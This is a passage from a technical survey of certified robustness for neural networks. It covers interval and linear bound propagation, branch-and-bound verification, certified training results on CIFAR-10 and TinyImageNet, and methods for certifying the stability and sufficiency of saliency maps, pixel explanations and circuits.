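IBP's lower bound on the margin is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input. But the true minimum is positive. ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) is never less than h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, so the minimum margin is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. IBP certifies this input only for ε below 0.25, while the prediction is safe for ε up to 0.5.

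Each hidden range is exact on its own, but error arises when the second layer adds the two units. h₁ reaches its lowest value only at x₂ = 0.2 and h₂ only at x₂ = 0.8, but IBP stores only the two ranges, so it combines their lowest values anyway. A simpler example is a network that copies x into two units and subtracts one from the other. Each copy has a range of width 2ε, so IBP returns a range of width 4ε for x − x, which is always 0. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

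### Keeping track of the inputs with CROWN

CROWN, a 2018 method, avoids this error by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of fixed numbers, so it can cancel terms before substituting the input range. For x − x, it gets exactly 0. In the two-layer example, it replaces ReLU(h₂) with the lower bound h₂, simplifies the margin's bound to 2x₁ − 1, and finds the true minimum of 0.4.

ReLU is not linear, so CROWN bounds it with one line below and one above. When a unit's range runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope between 0 and 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is larger than −l, and slope 0 otherwise.

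These lines still lose information about how units depend on each other. Suppose a margin is 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed with two separate units, for x between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 0.3, but the methods prove different lower bounds:

| Method | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 |
| CROWN with slope 0 or 1 | −0.7 |
| CROWN with slope ½ | −0.2 |
| CROWN after splitting at x = 0 | 0.3 |

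α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, which gives the third row. Splitting gives the last row because both units return x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so CROWN has nothing left to approximate in either half. Intervals would still give −0.7 for the positive half, because they ignore that both units have the same input.

Branch-and-bound repeats this kind of split. If the bound is too weak to decide a case, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be on or off, creates one case for each possibility, and computes new bounds for both. It discards every case with a positive margin and continues to split the others. β-CROWN adds the conditions from these splits ("this unit is on") to the bound calculation. The combined verifier, α,β-CROWN, is complete because a case in which every unit is fixed is an ordinary linear problem. However, n undecided units can produce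 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers stop at a time limit and leave some images undecided.

### How far exact verification reaches

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange extended the result to very simple networks in 2021. Better engineering is therefore unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Many practical cases are much easier, and the yearly competition VNN-COMP measures how many of them verifiers can solve.

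*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest with 25 sets of problems. Entrants earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

The regular track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its largest networks had 67 and 68 million parameters but only two and five inputs, so their input ranges are far easier to split than those of a network that takes thousands of pixels. The extended track included VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers in that track had at most 76,000 parameters. Researchers and companies proposed these problems as challenges, so a network's inclusion does not mean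 that any verifier solved its problems. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

How a network was trained can matter more for certification than its size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of unaltered images correctly and kept 73.3% accuracy under a standard suite of attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for this network. It certified 64.4% for the other network, whose training had included interval bounds.

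### Training a network to suit the proof

Certified training computes the loss from lower bounds on the margins, whereas ordinary training uses the margins on the original image. Suppose an image has margins of 2 and 3 over two rival classes. The usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻³), or 0.17. If IBP can guarantee margins of only −0.5 and 1, the certified loss is log(1 + e⁰·⁵ + e⁻¹), or 1.10. The certified loss is at least as high as the loss on any permitted image, so lowering it limits how high an attacker can push the loss.

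Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training with interval bounds works even though the bounds are loose for ordinary networks, because training can change the weights until the bounds become tight. At the start, the ranges are so wide that the certified loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with the ordinary loss and a perturbation radius of zero, then gradually increased the radius and the weight of the certified loss.

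Tight interval bounds may limit what a network can learn. In a network with no negative weights, for example, making a pixel brighter could never lower any score. The darkest and brightest permitted images would give every unit its lowest and highest values, so the interval for each score would be exact. But such a network could never treat a bright pixel as evidence against a class. Interval training still allows negative weights, but it discourages the cancellations between units that loosen the bounds, and some of these cancellations may help classification.

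### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained on linear relaxations alone, such as CROWN's, have consistently done worse than those trained on intervals, even though CROWN's bounds are usually tighter. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite an explanation from Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

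CROWN's choice of slope can make the bound jump. For a unit with a range from −1 to u, the lower line is the constant 0 when u is just below 1. When u is just above 1, the lower line is h itself, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in the weights that moves u past 1 therefore lowers this part of the bound from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

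The advantage of intervals thus seems to come from easier optimisation, but some results show that tighter bounds can help in training. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear bound for the final scores. With careful tuning, it reaches a clean accuracy of 76.3% and a certified accuracy of 60.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for pure intervals. Its advantage over pure intervals largely disappears at larger radii.

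### Mixing attacks with intervals

Recent methods combine the interval loss with adversarial training. The interval loss overestimates the worst case, and the loss on an adversarial example underestimates it, because the attack may have missed a worse change. MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

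With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval training. The best α can be very small because the interval loss is often much larger than the adversarial loss. If the adversarial loss is 0.5 and the interval loss is 40, an α of 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.895, and nearly half of that comes from the interval loss.

Another method, SABR, finds an adversarial example, then computes intervals for a small box around it, inside the permitted region. A smaller box gives tighter bounds but leaves most of the region unchecked.

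Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because they come from a verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, that checks the whole region after training.

Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certified network to reproduce the teacher's features just before the final layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to give adversarial examples the same class probabilities the teacher gives the original images. Neither teacher can be certified to any useful degree on CIFAR-10, but both have higher clean accuracy than certified networks.

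### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with the same training schedule and verifier and tuned each one systematically. Almost all improved on their published results, and the advantage of newer methods over older ones shrank considerably.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that a single result per method is misleading because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. For each method and radius, they tested 300 combinations of settings and kept those for which neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. They found that restoring Gowal's gradual change from ordinary to certified loss, which later researchers had dropped, was important for the older methods.

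Each pair in the table gives clean and then certified accuracy in percent. All radii are ℓ∞. "2024" means *CTBENCH*'s tuning, and "2026" means a setting chosen from the later search. TinyImageNet has 64-by-64 images in 200 classes. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2024 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
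| IBP, 2026 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2026 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, 2024 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR, 2026 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
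| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

At radius 2/255, combining adversarial attacks with interval bounds during training raised certified accuracy by about eight percentage points and clean accuracy by more than ten. The best methods are now within a point of each other in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that results can vary across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of up to half a point, so these differences do not clearly show which method is best.

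Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet as the best so far, but MTL-IBP, an older method, scores 2.5 points higher with better tuning. Their direct comparison with CC-Dist also needs caution. Their implementation of CC-Dist certified 59.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, almost five points less than De Palma reported. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

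All the ReLU networks, including those trained on interval bounds alone, reach about 35% certified accuracy at radius 8/255. Better verifiers could add little at this radius. Attacks reduce AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.7%, so at most 0.9% of the images could be safe but uncertified, compared with at most 3.3% at 2/255. SortNet does much better at 8/255. It uses units that work with sorted inputs instead of ReLUs, and it has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1.

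On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist has a clean accuracy of 28.6% and certifies 14.1% at a radius of 1/255.

Many of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers often tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues instead used a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning, almost all the results were worse. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.

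Verification is also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same choice of best settings.

The smallest CIFAR-10 radius allows a rough comparison with ℓ2 certificates. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 111/255. At the slightly smaller ℓ2 radius of 108/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% and a clean accuracy of 92.7%. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about nine points higher, but its clean accuracy is over 13 points lower. LipNeXt was also trained with generated images and uses a far larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proof method.

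### Generalisation and fairness

In 2022, De Bartolomeis and colleagues argued that certified defences hurt generalisation and fairness compared with adversarial training. Later results support part of the claim about generalisation. De Palma's certified networks have the same architecture as their adversarially trained teachers, but they do worse on unaltered test images and under attack:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean: teacher / certified (%) | Under attack: teacher / certified (%) |
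|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 / 81.6 | 73.3 / 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 / 55.1 | 41.6 / 36.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 / 43.8 | 34.2 / 32.3 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3 / 28.2 | 25.3 / 17.9 |

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the training method as well as the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure interval training with the 2024 tuning is more than 20 points below the teacher in clean accuracy, while CC-Dist is less than seven points below. A conclusion drawn from the methods available in 2022 may therefore overstate how much clean accuracy current methods lose at small radii, though it still fits the results at 8/255.

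"Generalisation" can also mean accuracy on images from a different source than the training set. For this kind of generalisation, by contrast, *CTBENCH* concludes that certified training has the potential to help.

The claim about fairness remains open because average accuracy does not show whether certified training harms some classes more than others. *CTBENCH* found that different certified models make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that some images are difficult for all of them. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare the per-class accuracy of certified and adversarially trained networks with up-to-date tuning.

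### What relaxations cannot represent

The low accuracy at large radii may mean that the proof methods themselves limit what a certified network can compute. Two theoretical results about intervals at first seem to conflict on this point. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that intervals cannot prove.

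The first theorem allows a small error and a network of any size, while the second concerns statements that allow no error. Together they imply that intervals can come arbitrarily close but cannot always be exact. Neither theorem establishes whether training can find a suitable network of practical size.

Baader and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024 to tighter relaxations, which allow exact bounds for more functions of a single input. With several inputs, however, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for some simple functions, whatever network computes them.

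Interval bounds and single-unit relaxations can both be loose, even for a network that computes the larger of two numbers. A ReLU network can compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its largest possible value is 1, but interval bounds give an upper bound of 2. The best single-unit relaxation replaces ReLU(a − b) with (a − b + 1)/2, which gives (a + b + 1)/2 and an upper bound of 1.5.

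Branch-and-bound removes this error by treating a > b and a ≤ b separately, so the theorem does not limit complete verifiers. It still applies to the bounds used in training, where splitting every image into many cases would take too long. A network with a built-in maximum also avoids the error, because the largest possible value of max(a, b) is the larger of the two upper bounds. This may be one reason for SortNet's advantage at 8/255, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at that perturbation size.

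### What the bounds explain

Interval bounds can show where a proof fails, such as the second layer in the two-layer example. In a larger network, a developer could compare the computed ranges with the values that attacks produce to find the layers where the bounds become much too wide. This would help them redesign the network or choose which units to split, but it would not show why the network predicted a particular class.

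CROWN produces a linear function of the inputs that lies below the margin for every permitted image. This looks more like an explanation, because the coefficients resemble the weights of a linear classifier and show exactly how much each input can lower the proven bound.

But these coefficients depend on how the verifier constructs the proof. For the input (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, a lower slope of 1 for the second unit gives the bound 2x₁ − 1, while a slope of 0 gives x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both bounds are valid for the same network and input, but the first gives x₂ no importance and the second gives both inputs equal importance. The first also happens to match the margin's gradient at the input. Only the first proves that the answer is safe, with a minimum of 0.4 compared with −0.1, so a verifier would prefer it for the strength of its proof.

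A verifier can contribute more directly to an explanation that identifies which pixels are enough to fix the network's answer, because it can try to prove that a given set of pixels is enough.

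## Guarantees for explanations

A certificate for a classifier's label does not cover its explanation, which an attacker can change while the label stays the same. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published an attack that does this to saliency maps. The attacker finds the K most important pixels in the original map, then adjusts the image in small steps that reduce those pixels' total importance, keeping the label unchanged and the image within a set distance of the original. Choosing each step requires knowing how the gradient changes as the image changes. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, so the attacker computes the steps on a copy of the network with smooth activations.

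*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) mentions a system that uses saliency maps to mark signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. An attack could make the map mark healthy tissue while the diagnosis stayed correct.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether defending the label protects the map. They trained one small MNIST network normally and another adversarially, attacked the maps of both, and measured how much of the most important quarter of the pixels stayed in that quarter. Adversarial training made almost no difference: the overlap was 58.5% with it and 57.3% without it, where two unrelated maps would share about 25%. The attack was strong (an ℓ2 norm of up to about 3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), and weaker attacks might give a different result. Training against the map attack itself raised the overlap above 80%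 with little loss of accuracy, but without a proven guarantee.

### Keeping most of the important pixels

A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear patch, and in 2019 Lee and colleagues used this to certify a radius within which the saliency map stays exactly the same. Levine and colleagues' method gives a weaker guarantee, that most of the top K pixels stay in the top K, but it works with any network and is fast enough for ImageNet.

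Like SmoothGrad, the method averages the saliency maps of noisy copies, but it first scales each map to between 0 and 1. The smoothing theorem then applies with a pixel's average importance replacing a class's vote share. An input change of length ρ cannot reverse the ranking of two pixels if Φ⁻¹ of their average importance differed by at least 2ρ/σ before the change.

Let h(i) be the average importance of the pixel ranked i. The theorem guarantees that at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K if

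Φ⁻¹(h(i)) − Φ⁻¹(h(2K − i)) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

For K = 10 and i = 8, the comparison is between the 8th and the 12th pixel. To remove three pixels from the top ten, an attack would have to replace them with three others, at least one of which started in 13th place or lower. But the original top eight all still rank above that pixel, so if it is in the top ten, they are too, and the attack can have removed at most two. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the required gap is 0.3. If the 8th pixel has an average importance of 0.70, the 12th can have at most 0.59.

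Sampling error makes the requirement stricter. An ImageNet map has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value, and the estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. With 50 noisy copies, the number usually recommended for SmoothGrad, each average is accurate only to within 0.395 at 95% confidence, so two entries would have to differ by at least 0.79. With 8,192 copies, the error falls to 0.031.

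Even then, Levine and colleagues could certify almost nothing for SmoothGrad, probably because a few entries in each map are very large, so scaling leaves nearly all the others close to zero. They therefore changed each map before averaging, for instance by setting the largest tenth of the entries to 1 and the rest to 0. An entry's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it is in the top tenth, and these shares are further apart than the scaled averages were.

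This version gave useful certificates for a ResNet-50 on 64 ImageNet images, with K equal to a fifth of the entries and ρ = 0.03. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, a change of length ρ can alter one value by less than 8, or every value by 0.02. Smoothing routinely certifies labels at radii more than ten times as large.

### Class activation maps

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses bound propagation to certify a different kind of map, the class activation map. These maps exist for networks that average the features of their last convolutional layer and pass the averages to a linear classifier. The class score is then a sum of contributions from the cells of a grid, as in BagNet, and the map displays these contributions. BagNet also limits how much of the image can influence one cell, whereas these networks have no such limit.

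The CORGI algorithm computes a range of values for each cell that holds for every image within a given ℓ∞ distance. If the lower end of every top-k cell's range is at least as high as the upper end of every other cell's range, the top k cells stay the same. For example, if the top two cells stay above 4.9 and no other cell can exceed 4.6, the top two cannot change. CORGI then searches for the largest distance at which this test succeeds.

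For one "no entry" sign, CORGI certified the top 15 of 576 cells at a radius of 0.0009, about a quarter of one 8-bit step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack displaced one of the 15 cells at a radius of 0.002 and all but three at 0.07. On 200 images of two kinds of traffic sign, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified radius, after Gu and colleagues excluded nine images with much larger ratios.

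CORGI's radius for the explanation map was almost always smaller than the certified radius for the label, so the map was harder to protect than the label on these networks. Both guarantees hold within the smaller radius. The method is slow, taking about a minute per image for a network with only four convolutional layers.

Requiring the top k cells to stay exactly the same is strict when the last cell included scores only slightly higher than the first one excluded. Gu and colleagues found that choosing k at a large gap between consecutive scores gives larger radii. Their relaxed version only requires that the top k cells stay among the top k₂, for some larger k₂.

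They also prove a version based on Lipschitz constants that uses the difference between two cells instead of the margin. They did not test it, because bounds on the constants were either loose or slow to compute for ordinary networks. In a network with length-preserving layers and an average before its final classifier, such a bound would follow from the design, and the same bound could certify both the label and the map.

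### Certifying pixels one at a time

A guarantee that 80% of the important pixels will stay important does not identify which ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. For each of 100 noisy copies of the image, they mark the top K% of pixels in the explanation map as important and the rest as unimportant. They certify a pixel's mark if they can establish that it is the same in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, they leave the pixel undecided.

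With σ = 0.15, the smoothing theorem gives a radius of 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.10, with 99.9% confidence. This covers a change of about 25 steps to a single colour value. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% would more than double the radius, but no pixel could then pass, because even agreement among all 100 copies establishes a share of only 93.3% at this confidence level.

The method works with any feature attribution that assigns a score to each pixel. Anani and colleagues tested it with twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that the networks classified with high confidence. It could certify almost no pixels in most gradient-based maps computed at the input. LRP and RISE did best overall. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the features at each layer. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the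 class score changes. It used 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network.

A map that ignored its input completely would be perfectly stable, and some of the most stable maps contained almost no information. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at the last layer of a ResNet-18, the maps formed nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and almost every pixel received a certificate. They also put four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and checked how many of the certified important pixels lay in the image of the class they were explaining. The gradient maps did no better than chance.

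A deletion test did not expose the problem either. Blanking the pixels that the grid patterns marked as important caused a sharp drop in the network's confidence, as it should for a faithful map. Anani and colleagues suspect that the regular pattern of holes disrupted the network whether or not those pixels mattered.

### Revealing more of the image

Some explanations select a few parts of an image as sufficient for the network's answer, but revealing a little more of the image can still change that answer. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's answers on masked copies of an image, selected patches that were enough for the answer "loggerhead sea turtle". Revealing three more patches changed the answer to "coral reef".

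An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if revealing up to r more patches never changes the model's answer. Soft stability instead measures the stability rate, which is the share of these additions that leave the answer unchanged. Both definitions compare against the answer for the selected patches alone, so confirming that the full image gets the same answer takes a separate check.

Xue and colleagues had certified hard stability in 2023 with multiplicative smoothing. Their method averages the network's class probabilities over many copies of the image in which each visible patch remains with probability λ. Revealing one more patch affects only the copies in which that patch remains, so it changes each class's average by at most λ. The winner can lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, which gives a certified radius of

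(winner's average − runner-up's average) / (2λ).

With averages of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 0.125, the radius is 2.8, so adding any two patches does not change the answer. The difference between the averages cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.25, this limit is two patches. A smaller λ raises the limit but hides more of the image. Jin and colleagues divide an image into 196 patches and select 49 as the explanation. With λ = 0.25, the network receives only about 12 of the 49 at a time, and its accuracy falls.

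Jin and colleagues estimate the stability rate of the original network by sampling:

1. Choose a random set of up to r hidden patches, with every possible set equally likely.
2. Reveal these patches together with the explanation and run the network.
3. Repeat this N times and calculate how often the answer stays the same.

The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

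N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 150 runs, whatever the size of the network or the image. If the answer stays the same in 141 of them, the estimate is 94%, and the true rate is at least 84% with 90% confidence.

These certificates and those from multiplicative smoothing guarantee different things, although Jin and colleagues describe the former as stronger. With 147 hidden patches, there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three. Even if all 150 samples keep the answer, they establish with 90% confidence only that at most 1.5% of the additions, or about 8,000, would change it. Someone choosing patches to mislead the network needs only one such addition. Multiplicative smoothing rules out all of them, but only for the smoothed network and within a very small radius.

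SHAP divides the score among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. On image classifiers, the patches selected by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those selected by gradient-based methods, and all the methods beat random selection. On a language model, the differences between methods were much less clear.

Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally made answers more stable with little loss of accuracy. The improvement was largest for the two ResNets. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually as smoothing increased, probably because their training already involves random masking.

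Jin and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this, but it is less convincing than the experiments. It gives a lower bound of 1 − Q/γ on the stability rate, where Q reflects how strongly the hidden patches can shift the score and γ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary. Smoothing changes the bound to 1 − λQ/γ, so with Q/γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 it rises from 60% to 80%. The theorem keeps γ fixed, but smoothing can also move the score closer to the boundary. If the score is a sum of one contribution per visible patch and the boundary is at zero, smoothing multiplies both Q and γ by λ, and the stability rate does not change.

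### Pixels that settle the answer

A verifier can give a stronger guarantee than sampling by proving that a set of pixels is sufficient to determine the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels take within a stated range. The set of all pixels is always a sufficient explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. *FAME* (2026) distinguishes a minimal explanation, from which no pixel can be dropped, from a minimum explanation, which has the fewest pixels possible.

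The usual method is greedy deletion, which the explanation tool VeriX applies to image classifiers. VeriX starts with every pixel fixed. Going through the pixels in some order, it frees one more at each step and uses a verifier to check whether the classifier's answer could now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, VeriX fixes the pixel again.

Take an image of four pixels, all with the value 1, and a classifier with the margin

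3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 4.5.

The margin is 3.5. Suppose that a free pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. Starting with the pixel that has the smallest weight, the search goes as follows:

| Pixel tested | Free pixels during the test | Lowest margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | x₄ | 2.5 | Leave free |
| x₃ | x₃, x₄ | 0.5 | Leave free |
| x₂ | x₂, x₃, x₄ | −1.5 | Fix |
| x₁ | x₁, x₃, x₄ | −2.5 | Fix |

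The explanation is {x₁, x₂}. As long as these two pixels stay at 1, the margin is at least 0.5, whatever values the other pixels take.

The result depends on the order in which the search tries the pixels. If it starts with x₁, it can free that pixel, which leaves a lowest margin of 0.5, but it then has to fix all the others, so the explanation becomes {x₂, x₃, x₄}. Both explanations are minimal and both proofs are correct, but the second explanation is larger and leaves out the pixel with the greatest weight. A pixel's absence from a sufficient explanation therefore doesn't prove that the pixel has no effect on the network's output.

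*Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) compares several deletion orders. One uses linear coefficients, which a method such as CROWN can compute for every pixel. The coefficients depend on how the verifier builds its proof, but here this affects only the size of the explanation, because a verifier still checks every deletion.

With an incomplete verifier, the search may fix pixels unnecessarily, so the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. Testing pixels one by one takes 784 proofs for an MNIST image and 50,176 for a 224 × 224 photograph.

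### How robust training shrinks an explanation

The more robust a network is, the more pixels a verifier can free and the smaller the explanation becomes, until it is empty. In the four-pixel example, suppose that free pixels can fall only to 0.6 instead of 0. Freeing all four then lowers the margin by at most 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which leaves a margin of at least 0.3. No pixel has to be fixed, so the explanation is empty. In this sense, an ordinary ℓ∞ certificate is a sufficient explanation that contains no pixels.

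An empty explanation proves that the label is stable within the range, but it does not show which parts of the image matter. Widening the range returns pixels to the explanation. The search that starts with the smallest weight fixes only x₁ when free pixels can fall to 0.5, but it fixes both x₁ and x₂ when they can fall to 0. A sufficient explanation is therefore hard to interpret without the range used to compute it.

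Durand addresses the problem during training with Feature Subset Certified Training, which enforces robustness only to changes in selected subsets of the pixels, so the network can still depend on the others. He tests it on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and presents it as a first step towards a better balance between accuracy and short explanations. The training also influences which pixels the explanations contain, because a verifier can more easily free pixels that the network was trained to be robust to.

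For large photographs, the explanation is more likely to be too long than empty. *FAME* notes that even robustly trained ImageNet classifiers may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels. An explanation would then have to fix nearly the whole image.

### Circuits with proofs

Greedy deletion can also remove parts of the network instead of pixels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers. They look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually replace everything outside it with fixed values, which is called patching, and check on sample inputs that the output stays nearly the same. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that the output stays nearly the same instead of checking it on samples.

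Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. An input-robust circuit gives nearly the same scores as the full network for every image in a region around the samples, while the parts outside the circuit keep fixed values. A patching-robust circuit gives nearly the same scores as the full network on the sample images, even when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for some image in the region. To prove the first guarantee, they combine the full network and the circuit into one network, give both the same image, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their scores. For the second, the full network and the circuit receive different images, and the full network supplies the values for the parts outside the circuit.

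Both guarantees allow a tolerance, δ. If each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's, the two give the same label whenever the network's margin is above 2δ. For smaller margins, the labels may differ even though the proof is valid.

Hadad and colleagues compared their circuits with circuits found by sampling. They used vision networks common in verification research, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Their circuits matched the network throughout the region. They report that even infinitesimal changes to the input made the sampled circuits unfaithful. This cannot be literally true of a circuit safely within the tolerance, because a ReLU network's scores change continuously, so a small enough change to the input would keep the circuit within the tolerance. But the result suggests that agreement on samples can be very fragile. The proofs are limited to networks that a verifier can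 handle, and each proof involves both the network and its circuit.

Finding a small circuit is harder than finding a small set of pixels. Fixing an additional pixel can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, but adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Value |
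|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

Exclusive or (⊕) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂, and v₁ alone is a faithful circuit. Adding v₂ changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is wrong.

Greedy deletion, trying v₁ to v₆ in order, removes only v₆. It keeps each of the other five because what remains after removing that component alone no longer cancels. The search therefore ends with five components when one would be enough. Even {v₁, v₂, v₃} is minimal in the sense that no single component can be dropped, although v₂ and v₃ can be dropped together. Hadad and colleagues give algorithms for stronger forms of minimality that exclude such cases, but these generally require more calls to the verifier.

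The circuit {v₂, v₄} also reproduces the output exactly, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither component can be dropped. This circuit suggests that the network calculates x₂ by cancelling x₁, while {v₁} suggests that it copies x₂. A proof of agreement can't show which account is correct, because both circuits agree with the network on every input.

### Faithfulness and human judgement

An explanation can be proved stable, sufficient or in agreement with part of the network and still be hard for a person to understand. A sufficient set might consist of scattered pixels that form no recognisable object, and a proved circuit might contain thousands of components. Hadad and colleagues make the common assumption that smaller circuits are easier to interpret, but size is only a rough substitute for testing whether people understand a circuit.

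*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying both the faithfulness and the stability of an explanation. The method would combine a guarantee for the prediction with a lower bound on a faithfulness score and an upper bound on instability. It would abstain outside the conditions where these hold. The guarantee is statistical and holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data or differ from it within limits. An attacker's image may not meet this condition. The certificate also depends on the chosen faithfulness score, and scores based on deleting pixels can be misleading, as the grid patterns showed.

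According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), benchmarks for attributions often disagree with one another. Researchers also do not yet know which mathematical requirements people want an explanation to satisfy, or whether meeting them makes it more useful. A study could test usefulness by showing people certified and uncertified explanations and asking them to predict how the network will respond when part of the image changes. For medical images, the participants would have to be specialists, whose time is expensive.

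## Why a larger certified radius costs clean accuracy

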